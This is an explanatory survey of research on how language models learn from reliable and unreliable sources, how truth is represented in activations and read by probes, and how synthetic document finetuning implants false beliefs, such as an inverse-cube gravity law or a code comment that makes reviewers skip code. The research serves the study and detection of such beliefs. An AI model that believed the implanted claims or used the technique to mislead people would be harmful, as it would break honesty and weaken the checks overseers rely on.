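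In the first stage, definitions tagged R always agree with the answers to the questions. The data contains "R xyz Cleopatra", and elsewhere the question "What did xyz do?" has the answer "Queen". Definitions tagged U never agree with the answers. The data contains "U abc Socrates", but the answers about abc don't fit Socrates. For instance, they put abc in the 19th century. Each definition and each question is a separate training example, so to benefit from the definition of xyz, the model has to store the link between xyz and Cleopatra and combine it with facts it has already learned about Cleopatra.

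The model trained on five questions about each alias, and the researchers tested it on the sixth. Compared with aliases that had no definition, it did better on those with an R definition and slightly worse on those with a U definition. The improvement is ordinary learning, since using the R definitions makes the training answers easier to predict. The slightly worse performance shows that the model had also absorbed some of the U definitions, although they made its training answers harder to predict.

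The second stage contains only definitions, which use new aliases for other people, such as "R bgn Darwin" and "U qwe Curie". Answers are then scored as if both definitions were true. If the model has learned the second one, it should answer that qwe was a scientist. The model answered more questions correctly about aliases tagged R than about aliases tagged U.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the gap as small but significant. They averaged it over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people into groups. The gap was wider when they asked for the name directly ("What is the name of bgn?"), although overall accuracy was lower. A dataset about films, books and other creative works gave similar results, with a smaller gap on the ordinary questions.

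### Why this is a change in how the model learns

Before the second stage, the model had no information about bgn or qwe. It was then trained on the definition of each equally often, and its training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so it had memorised both sentences about equally well. The test questions contain no tags. The second stage also contains no questions, so using the R definitions did not give a model a lower loss than ignoring them. The difference must therefore come from how a training step on each sentence changes the model's other answers.

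A short calculation makes this more precise. Let $\ell_d$ be the loss on the definition "R bgn Darwin" and $\ell_q$ the loss on the question about what bgn did, with the answer "Scientist". A small gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the definition changes the loss on the question to approximately

$$\ell_q(\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell_d)\approx \ell_q(\theta)-\alpha\,\langle\nabla\ell_q,\nabla\ell_d\rangle .$$

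If the inner product of the two gradients is zero, the model learns to recite the definition, but its answer to the question stays the same. If the inner product is 5 for one definition and 2 for another, a training step on the first lowers the loss on the question two and a half times as much as a step on the second at the same learning rate. The inner product depends on the parameters $\theta$, which the first stage of training set. That stage taught the model facts about xyz and abc, and left the parameters at a point where a new R definition affects related answers more than a new U definition does.

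Researchers call this kind of learning meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Some algorithms, such as MAML, are designed to find parameters from which later training will generalise well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect they found implicit meta-learning because ordinary training produced it.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

In the main experiment, the tags predicted perfectly whether a definition was true. The researchers then made the tags less reliable by adding false R definitions and true U definitions to the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags in the second stage. The gap widened as the tags became more informative.

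At 95 per cent reliability, the model absorbed the few false R definitions more than the few true U ones in the first stage, even though it had also trained on questions that showed which definitions were true. Trust in a source can therefore outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim. A model that learns this way would discount much of what an unreliable site publishes, but it would also absorb the occasional error from a reliable one more readily.

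Word order also matters, and the standard order is tag, alias, name. When the name came before the alias, the model did very poorly on direct questions about names, and the tags made no difference. This fits the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". With the order alias, name, tag, the tags' effect disappeared on direct questions but remained, though weaker, on ordinary ones. In training on that order, the model has to predict the name before it has read the tag, which may be why the tag has less influence.

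The effect was stronger in larger models, and among Pythia models it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This is probably partly because larger models have learned more facts about people like Socrates, which are needed to detect that an answer doesn't fit. The effect also appeared in Llama2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. The results for T5-3B, which has a different design, were unclear.

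In Pythia-1B, the effect was generally stronger with smaller batches and practically vanished when the whole dataset was in one batch. Rolnick and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger batches helped when the label errors were random.

Pretraining isn't necessary for this effect. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on a task where each alias stands for a number between 0 and 99 and the questions ask whether that number is in a list of eight. The tags again affected how much the model learned from new definitions. With more than the original 12 training questions per alias, the model could easily reach 99 per cent accuracy, but the definitions no longer made a difference. The model evidently relied on definitions only when it had too few questions to work out the number from them.

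The image version replaces words with pictures of handwritten digits. An alias is a three-by-three grid of digits, and its meaning is a grid of nine letters. In a definition, a row of black and white squares above the grid is the tag, and the label gives all nine letters. In a question, a border marks one digit, and the network must give the letter at that position. The researchers trained a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters on all the data together, drawing new pictures at every step. With 50 or more pairs of grids, the network did much better on grids it knew only from definitions with the reliable tag than on grids it knew only from definitions with the unreliable one, and the advantage grew with the number of pairs. Using new pictures also addresses the concern that the effect depends on repeating the same examples, which the language experiments did for 10 to 20 epochs,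 far more than is usual in pretraining.

### Possible explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main hypothesis, gradient alignment, builds on earlier work which found that training with small batches favours parameters at which different batches have gradients pointing in similar directions, and that smaller batches strengthen this tendency. In the first stage, the R definitions are compatible with their questions, so training could reach a point where their gradients align, while the U definitions conflict with their questions, so their gradients would align less. If this pattern carries over to new definitions, the inner product in the formula will be larger for those tagged R.

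The researchers measured the gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. The gradients of R definitions and their questions had higher inner products and cosine similarities. The squared distance between them was the same or larger for R, probably because R definitions have longer gradients. These measurements confirm that the model was already prepared to learn more from R definitions, but they don't show why. The batch-size results are better evidence that small-batch training is responsible, though changing the batch size can affect training in other ways.

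The other hypothesis, selective retrieval, is that the model stores both kinds of definition but learns in the first stage to use only those stored in the way typical of R when answering questions. New R definitions would then be stored in a similar way, so the model would use them too. The two hypotheses are compatible, because the first concerns what causes the effect and selective retrieval concerns how the network produces it. However, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, the paper's first author, reports in a 2024 summary with the same title that a probe failed to find the expected difference for definitions in the standard word order, even though the effect occurred with that order. He concludes that selective retrieval is wrong or incomplete as stated.

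A simpler explanation is that the model learned what the tags mean. If R means "is" and U means "isn't", the second stage teaches it that bgn is Darwin and qwe isn't Curie, and we would expect the answers it gives. Krasheninnikov objects that this explains how the model would read a tagged definition in its prompt, but not why a training step on one would change its answers to questions without a tag. The second stage only trains the model to make the definitions themselves more probable.

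*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related interpretation. Abduction means inferring the hypothesis that best explains some observations. Here the hypothesis would be that R is a reliable source and U is not, which would explain the first-stage questions. This describes the inference well but doesn't explain how gradient steps carry it out.

None of these accounts explains how the model treated definitions with a third tag, which it first saw in the second stage. It did better on direct questions about names for these definitions than for those tagged R. The model may therefore have learned to discount U without learning to trust R more than an unknown source. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, however, the model absorbed R definitions more than those with the new tag. The gap between R and U appeared in both cases, so it is the safer finding.

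### When two sources contradict each other

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger effect in a simpler test. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which describe each chatbot differently. For example, one might say that a chatbot answers in German and the other that it gives the opposite of an adjective. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contains descriptions without a source, which agree with one of the two. The researchers defined a source's reliability as the share of these descriptions that match it. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and then asked it to describe the other 20 chatbots.

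| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. At 75 per cent reliability, the model matched TechNews far more than 75 per cent of the time. This resembles the result for the ten copies of one question, where the model always favoured the majority answer.

The effect is probably larger because the model has to choose between two competing descriptions. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, each alias has only one definition, and the model either uses it or guesses. The GPT-3 result is also easier to explain, because descriptions without a source usually repeat TechNews, and the model can apply this pattern to the remaining chatbots. Because the experiment has only one stage of training, it can't show whether the model also came to learn differently from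 the two sources.

Berglund and colleagues' experiment tested only whether the model recalls the reliable source's description. Early tests of whether it also behaves as that source described were inconclusive. Their other experiments, which had no unreliable sources, suggest that acting on a description is harder than recalling it. Even models much smaller than GPT-3 could recall the descriptions, but GPT-3 scored at most 6 per cent when it had to act on a description it had seen in one wording, compared with 2 per cent without fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it reached 17 per cent.

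### Sources named in the prompt

Most recent research on how models weigh sources puts the source in the prompt. This research matters for chatbots that search the web, because they combine pages of very different quality. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting records about an invented person, place or product and measured how the models' answers shifted when each record had a source. The sources were invented too, so the models could judge them only by type. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

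*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) kept the content the same and changed only the name of its source. In twelve models, the name alone often decided which item the model chose, and telling the models to disregard the source had little effect. Some preferences varied sensibly with the topic. Models chose papers labelled with a leading medical journal 96 per cent of the time when the topic was health, but 19 per cent when it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the source was identified. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 per cent of comparisons when it saw the service's name, but in 53 per cent when it saw its handle on X.

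A preference for certain sources is useful only if those sources are more accurate. To test this, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news site gave another figure and asked again. Suppose the true answer is 40, the model first answers 50, and it is then told that the site gives 80. If it now answers 65, it has moved 15 towards a figure less accurate than its own. The researchers measured whether models moved more for sites with higher reliability ratings and more for claims that would improve their answers. On both measures the models were near chance, and a site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. Newer and larger models were better at judging claims but no better at judging sources. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so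 current models may differ.

This seems to conflict with the clear ranking Schuster and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Telling a government agency from an anonymous user is easier than telling a careful news site from a careless one, and comparing two sources directly makes the difference more obvious. Schuster and colleagues also found that models favour popular sources, which is consistent with both sets of results.

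Some models can identify reliable sources but still repeat claims from unreliable ones. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents in the style of an encyclopedia, a newspaper, fan fiction and other sources. All the models could identify the better sources. But when the only document with an answer was untrustworthy, every model repeated its claim more than 35 per cent of the time, and most did so almost always, despite instructions to ignore such documents. They did much better when a trustworthy document contradicted the claim, and models that reason before answering did best.

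Some of these results are affected by what the model learned about sources' reputations in pretraining. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) avoids this by inventing informants and stating in the prompt how accurate each has been. This resembles the R and U tags, except that the model can read each informant's record when it answers.

Weighing a source in the prompt is a different ability from learning more from reliable sources in training. When a model reads a prompt, it sees the claim and its source together, and its parameters stay fixed. In training, the source can affect how the parameters change, but people who later ask about the claim usually don't mention where it came from. A model might therefore reject a fan-fiction page in its prompt and still repeat a claim that it learned from fan fiction.

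Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the two abilities directly by putting each definition before the questions about its alias, during both training and testing. The model learned to rely on R definitions and ignore U definitions, including new ones. When the definitions were separate training examples, the model still absorbed some of the U definitions, even in the first stage, where its other training data contradicted all of them.

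## How a model can come to represent truth internally

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, tags distinguished reliable definitions from unreliable ones. Ordinary text rarely has such tags, yet researchers can often tell from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes that models learn to represent truth because false statements tend to appear together, so detecting one helps a model predict what comes next.

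### Linear probes for truth

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as "true". The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found such directions by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

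$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}.$$

"The Geometry of Truth" (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on short, uncontroversial statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers judged with more than 95 per cent accuracy whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning. The two topics have little in common, so the probes must have picked up something fairly general.

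Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing the activations would change the model's answers. They asked the 13-billion-parameter model to label statements about Spanish words as true or false. When the statements were false, they added a truth direction found from statements about cities to the activations. The effect was 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. Subtracting the direction when the statements were true had an effect of 0.97 on the corresponding scale.

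### Learning which authors are truthful

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn about truth by learning about authors. An author who is right about vaccines is probably right about the climate too, and truthful authors may share other features, such as a formal style. A model can therefore predict the rest of a text better if it infers what kind of author wrote it. The researchers call a group of similar authors a persona.

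One test of this idea used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only a model's activations for the question could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning the model on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent, while fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it.

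The model may have learned something simpler than truthfulness, though. Many TruthfulQA questions have a false premise, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2 to 59.4 per cent, a gain within the margin of error.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled all the training data. They trained a small model on equations by simulated authors, and each equation began with its author's name. Every operator had a right and a wrong meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one dataset, some authors were usually right about every operator and others were usually wrong. In the other, each of the main authors was right about a different pair of operators.

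The researchers then tested the model on an operator that certain authors had never used in the training data. With the first dataset, it continued a truthful author's equations correctly and an untruthful author's incorrectly. With the second, it continued the most truthful author's equations incorrectly, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator. Truthfulness generalised to the new operator only when the same authors were right about many things.

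Probes could recover both the right and the wrong answer from the first model's activations, whichever author the equation named. The model seems to have computed both and then selected one. But the author names work much like source tags, so the experiment doesn't show how a model could detect falsehood without such tags.

### What a model gains by detecting a falsehood

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* removes the names. Each training sequence, such as "France Paris Italy Rome", contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In a share $\rho$ of the sequences, both attributes are right. In the rest, both are random draws from the list of all attributes. The only clue that a sequence is false is that its first attribute doesn't fit its subject.

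Suppose there are four attributes and 20 per cent of sequences are false, so $\rho=0.8$. In those sequences a random draw is still right a quarter of the time, so the second attribute is right in $0.8+0.2/4=85$ per cent of all sequences, and each wrong attribute appears in 5 per cent. A model that has learned the facts but doesn't use the first pair does best by predicting each attribute with a probability equal to its frequency.

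A model that checks the first pair can do better. If the first attribute is wrong, the sequence must be false, and the best prediction for the second attribute gives each option a probability of 25 per cent. If the first attribute is right, the sequence is probably true, with probability $0.8/0.85=0.94$. The best prediction then gives the right second attribute a probability of $0.94+0.06/4$, or about 0.956. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on the second attribute.

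| First attribute | Share of sequences | Loss if the model ignores the first pair | Loss if it uses the first pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 0.288 | 0.229 |
| Wrong | 15% | 2.287 | 1.386 |
| All sequences | 100% | 0.588 | 0.403 |

Most of the gain comes from the false sequences, where the model avoids confidently predicting an answer that is usually wrong. Ordinary next-word training therefore rewards the model for checking the first pair.

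With more attributes, a random draw is less often right by accident, and the first pair reveals more reliably whether the sequence is false. As the number of attributes grows, the gain approaches

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

This is 0.50 when 20 per cent of sequences are false, and it peaks at 0.69 when half are. It is only 0.056 when 1 per cent are false, as in most of the paper's experiments.

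To find out whether falsehoods cluster in real text, the researchers used 2,913 news articles annotated with whether each event happened. About 2.1 per cent of the mentions they counted were of events that certainly didn't happen. Two mentions from the same article were both of such events about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that false statements cluster, because an article that truthfully reports that a strike didn't take place also adds to the count.

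### How the trained network does it

The simplest network in the paper has one layer, which averages information from all the words so far, and a normalisation step, which rescales the result to a fixed length. Each subject and attribute has its own coordinate as an input, written $e$, and another as a possible output, written $u$. Let $g(x)$ be the right attribute for subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs. After training, the first pair contributes approximately

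$$\underbrace{-\alpha e_x+\beta u_{g(x)}}_{\text{from the subject}}\;+\;\underbrace{\alpha e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta u_y}_{\text{from the attribute}}.$$

For "France Paris", the subject adds a positive term for Paris and the attribute adds an equal negative one, so the two cancel. The two France terms also cancel, leaving nothing. For "France Rome", the subject adds a positive term for Paris, but the attribute adds a negative term for Rome. The other two terms are for France and Italy, so all four remain.

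The leftover terms make the network's internal vector longer, so normalisation shrinks every entry more, including the one that supports the correct second attribute. Suppose every nonzero entry has size 1 before normalisation. After a true first pair, the vector has two nonzero entries, one marking the position in the sequence and one supporting the correct second attribute. Its length is $\sqrt2$, so normalisation reduces each entry to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. After a false first pair, the vector has six nonzero entries and a length of $\sqrt6$, so normalisation reduces each entry to $1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$.

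In a network with 20 subjects, 20 attributes and the paper's scaling, this lowers the probability of the correct second attribute from about 94 to 35 per cent. The first subject's correct attribute also gets about 35 per cent, because the leftover vote for it is equally strong.

Normalisation also lets a linear probe tell true sequences from false ones. The position marker starts at the same size in every sequence, but after normalisation it is 0.71 in true sequences and 0.41 in false ones, so the probe can use that entry alone.

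Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones at the first attribute. The vector there is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so a probe's score is also such a sum. The combined score of "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" must therefore equal that of "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so a probe can't place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

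### Facts first, then the truth signal

A network can detect that "France Rome" is wrong only after it has learned that Paris belongs to France. A one-layer model trained on 512 subjects, with 1 per cent of sequences false, learned the facts first. Within 1,000 batches, it gave the right attribute a probability of nearly 1, even in false sequences. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the right attribute after a false first pair.

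Image classifiers with partly wrong labels usually learn shared patterns before they memorise individual pictures. Here memorisation comes first, because the shared pattern is a comparison with memorised facts. Detecting falsehood also brings only a small gain, which probably adds to the delay. The signal took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when only one in a thousand was false. With no false sequences, it appeared in the simplest network, which had to average over all the words, but not in models that could learn where to direct their attention.

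The researchers also trained small but otherwise standard models on English sentences about real facts, grouped in pairs where both sentences were true or both were false. These models also memorised the facts first, then developed a truth signal.

### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

If pretrained models have learned that false statements tend to appear together, false sentences in a prompt should make the models less likely to state the next fact correctly. The researchers tested this on Llama 3 8B with sentences about the languages people speak. The right answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and late layers. When the researchers moved the activations in the direction associated with true sentences, the right answer tended to become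 more probable, even after false sentences.

They also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in pretraining. Each test was a sequence of statements, with either true or false statements before the last one. The table shows how often the model completed facts correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements, and how well a probe distinguished true earlier statements from false ones. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

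| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe score (area under the curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The truth signal and the knowledge of facts grew together, without the clear gap seen in the small models. One likely reason is that a large model is exposed to new facts throughout training. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation produces the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The pretrained models therefore probably use a different mechanism from the toy network, though the results from them still support the idea that false context matters.

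*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds evidence that the truth signal depends on context. Moving one sentence along a truth direction partly moved related later sentences. But context irrelevant to a sentence's truth also shifted the sentence's position considerably.

### Truth, plausibility or popularity

A probe might detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on true and false statements about several topics. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding other negated statements to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60 per cent. A probe that detects whether two words belong together would make this mistake, because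 negating the sentence doesn't change how closely "earth" and "sun" are related.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the problem depends partly on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on ordinary statements in layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all negated statements, while probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so their result must have some other cause as well.

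Marks and Tegmark tested whether their probes were detecting plausibility. For ordinary statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model gave the text. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some of the negated datasets, which suggests that the truth probes use more than plausibility.

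Marks and Tegmark's intervention results are less clear. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction for likely text also made it accept false statements, with an effect of 0.70. They couldn't explain why this worked so well.

Probes also separate true statements from false ones less well when the wording is unfamiliar. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote statements with typing errors, in unusual word order or in another language. Probes scored at least 0.96 on the original statements, but scores fell as the wording became less like typical training text. This happened even with new probes trained on the altered statements, so the drop wasn't just a failure of the old probes to transfer.

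Methods that find a direction without true or false labels are even harder to interpret. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that such methods can pick out whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, even if it is unrelated to knowledge.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may learn what is commonly said rather than what is true. In the toy data, the "right" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. If "France" usually appeared with "Lyon", the network would learn to treat "Paris" as false. Marks and Tegmark note that they can't use their simple statements to distinguish truth from common belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that truth probes can even classify a false claim as true after a model is fine-tuned on many documents that presuppose it.

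*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence that models represent whether a claim is true separately from whether people believed it. It compares falsehoods that people in an earlier era believed with ones they did not, and finds that the direction separating them is almost unrelated to the truth direction. This may not hold for misconceptions that are still common, since a model's training data may contain many more corrections of the old ones.

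Truth directions also vary between tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts about cities performed much worse on statements that required counting how many of five cities were in a given country. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on cases where a model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all these cases together did well on each. The researchers conclude that models have both general truth directions and more specific ones.

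### A truth signal need not make a model truthful

In the toy network, the truth signal makes the model less likely to give the right answer after a false statement. This improves its predictions because false statements in the data follow other false statements. The signal would help a model continue a conspiracy theory as much as an encyclopedia article.

Even when a probe can read the truth, the model may give a different answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes tend to be more accurate than models' own outputs, and that some researchers have taken this as evidence that models lie. They point to other possible causes, including that probes are often better calibrated when the model is uncertain.

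Interventions test more directly whether a model uses the signal, but the results differ. Marks and Tegmark found strong effects with prompts that asked the model to label statements as true or false. Ying and colleagues instead used 1,024 factual questions and measured how far each direction moved Llama-8B towards the correct answer and away from a wrong one. Most of the specific directions helped, raising the odds of the correct answer by about 5 per cent on average, but the general direction lowered the odds by about 7 per cent.

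One explanation they suggest is that the general direction is only a mixture of specific ones, and that the model uses the specific ones to produce its answers. A probe could then detect falsehoods across many topics by reading a direction that has little influence on those answers.

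## False facts taught through synthetic documents

A model's truth signal depends on the facts the model has learned, and new training text can change those facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of machine-written documents that all presupposed the same false claim, then tested whether the models only repeated the claim or also reasoned and acted on it. This technique, called synthetic document finetuning, interests AI safety researchers partly because they could use it to create models with known false beliefs and test detection methods on them.

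### Twenty-four false claims and three ways to teach them

The researchers wrote 24 false claims and grouped them by how strongly they conflict with what a model has already learned. The grouping depends partly on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Group | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad government in December 2024 failed | None, since the data ends before the event |
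| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 | Some texts report the real result |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge contradicts the claim |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Basic knowledge contradicts the claim |

Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description for the cake claim, for example, says that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F instead of the usual 350°F and use frozen butter. Such details make a claim more believable. They can also answer questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year would be the same length under a different law of gravity.

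In the main experiments, the researchers taught Llama 3.3 70B one claim at a time. The simplest method was a system prompt, an instruction the model reads before each conversation. Claude wrote 20 of these for each claim, and the researchers used the most convincing one. They also tried AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to link a subject (the best temperature for baking a cake, for example) to a new answer (450°F).

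For synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents about each claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, for a total of 20 million tokens and a cost of roughly $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and started every synthetic document with the same short marker, which the finetuned model was not trained to predict. Without these two steps, the finetuned model brought up the false claim too often in unrelated conversations. The steps let the model absorb the claim while learning to raise the topic unprompted only after the marker.

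### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much a taught claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining, and they test it in three ways.

One test is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks that don't mention it. After training on the cake documents, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate requires several steps of reasoning, because an oven's temperature affects how long it lasts.

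The researchers also challenged the model on the claims. In one test, the instructions began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In others, the model had to find the falsehoods in a text that supported the claim, or defend its answers over four turns while a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pointed out contradictions.

Finally, truth probes showed whether the model's activations for the false claim resembled those for true statements. The researchers fitted an ordinary probe to 200 general-knowledge statements and counted a claim as implanted only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the correct answer false.

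### What each method achieved

The table gives the general pattern for the three methods. All of them did worse on egregious claims.

| Test | System prompt | Weight editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the claim in related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Claim survives a challenge | Often not | Rarely | Usually |
| Ordinary truth probe labels the claim true | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
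| Stricter probe labels the claim true | No | No | Only for some recent events |

The Kansas claim illustrates the difference between prompting a model and training it on documents. In reality, 59 per cent of voters rejected the amendment. After the warning about false finetuning, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. The same warning was enough to make the prompted model answer that voters had defeated the amendment, so that model evidently still had the correct answer.

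In the debate, the model trained on documents defended the false result with details from its training, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was problematic. But the debate was not a hard test, because Claude argued mainly that such a narrow win could not have had such swift legal effects, and a model defending a genuine 52–48 result would be right to reject that argument. The researchers also confronted models with outside facts that contradicted their claims, and the models often reconciled the two vaguely.

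AlphaEdit probably failed because it links one subject to one answer, whereas the story of the Kansas vote has many connected parts. The model can't connect an edit to the rest of the story if it includes too little context, but with too much, the edit attaches to the surrounding words instead of the subject. Using up to 100 rewordings of each statement didn't consistently help.

The documents used to teach the false claims were all in English, but the model gave the false answers just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

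Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones accepted the false claims as readily as the smaller ones, or more so. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also adopted them strongly after training on synthetic conversations. When the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning, the false documents still worked just as well. All these models are much weaker than the best current ones, though, so the trend may not continue.

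### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning did not consistently make false answers rarer. The researchers tested this on six of the claims with Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They told it to think critically and varied the amount of thinking, for example from no steps to 30, or from a simulated five seconds to a full working day. Beyond about 1,200 tokens, the model only repeated itself.

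In one case, Qwen's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but its final answer was still 450°F. Its reasoning switched between the true and false claims in at most 10 per cent of cases. It usually switched to the true claim when the false one was egregious, and to the false claim when that was more plausible.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning what they have learned. The choice of claims may matter too. A model can't work out the result of a Kansas vote by reasoning alone, and the two egregious claims in this test were about customs. One was the cake temperature, and the other was a code comment that supposedly leads most reviewers to skip the lines below it. The six claims did not include the gravity claim, which a model could check against the orbits of the planets.

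### Where the model resists

After training on the gravity claim, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text. The documents had apparently given the model a new answer without removing the old one, and the form of the question determined which one it used. Models also tended to reject egregious claims when given full descriptions of the true and false versions side by side and asked which was more likely.

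Less plausible claims needed more documents. Models typically began to adopt a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, they had already strongly adopted the more plausible claims, as measured by simple questions, while adoption of egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000. For egregious claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked much less well than using many different ones. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, the rate of false answers for an egregious claim about code comments fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

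The researchers also looked for measures, taken before training, that would predict which claims a model would adopt. One was the probability that the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Its fit with the results was about 0.6 on four of five tests (the paper labels this statistic r in one place and r² in another). Another was the model's rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10. Its fit was only 0.14 to 0.20 on the three tests that asked for the answer itself. On the two tests that asked the model to judge the claim, its fit was 0.58 and 0.73, at least as good as the first predictor's. As in the gravity example, the model seems to rely more on its older knowledge when judging a claim than when answering a question.

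Less plausible false claims are also distinguishable from true ones in the model's internal activations. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics that they had not taught. They fitted a linear probe to 59 of the 60 topics, using the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. This test is stricter than an ordinary probe, which checks only whether a false claim resembles other true statements, because it searches for any direction that separates the taught falsehoods from the truth.

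The stricter probe correctly classified the egregious and subtle claims as false. It failed on all five claims about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about events before it, so by this measure those eight claims were indistinguishable from real knowledge. The 20 true claims were included to stop the probe from succeeding merely by detecting synthetic documents. When the researchers left them out, the probe did better on claims about events before the cutoff, so the documents leave some trace of their origin.

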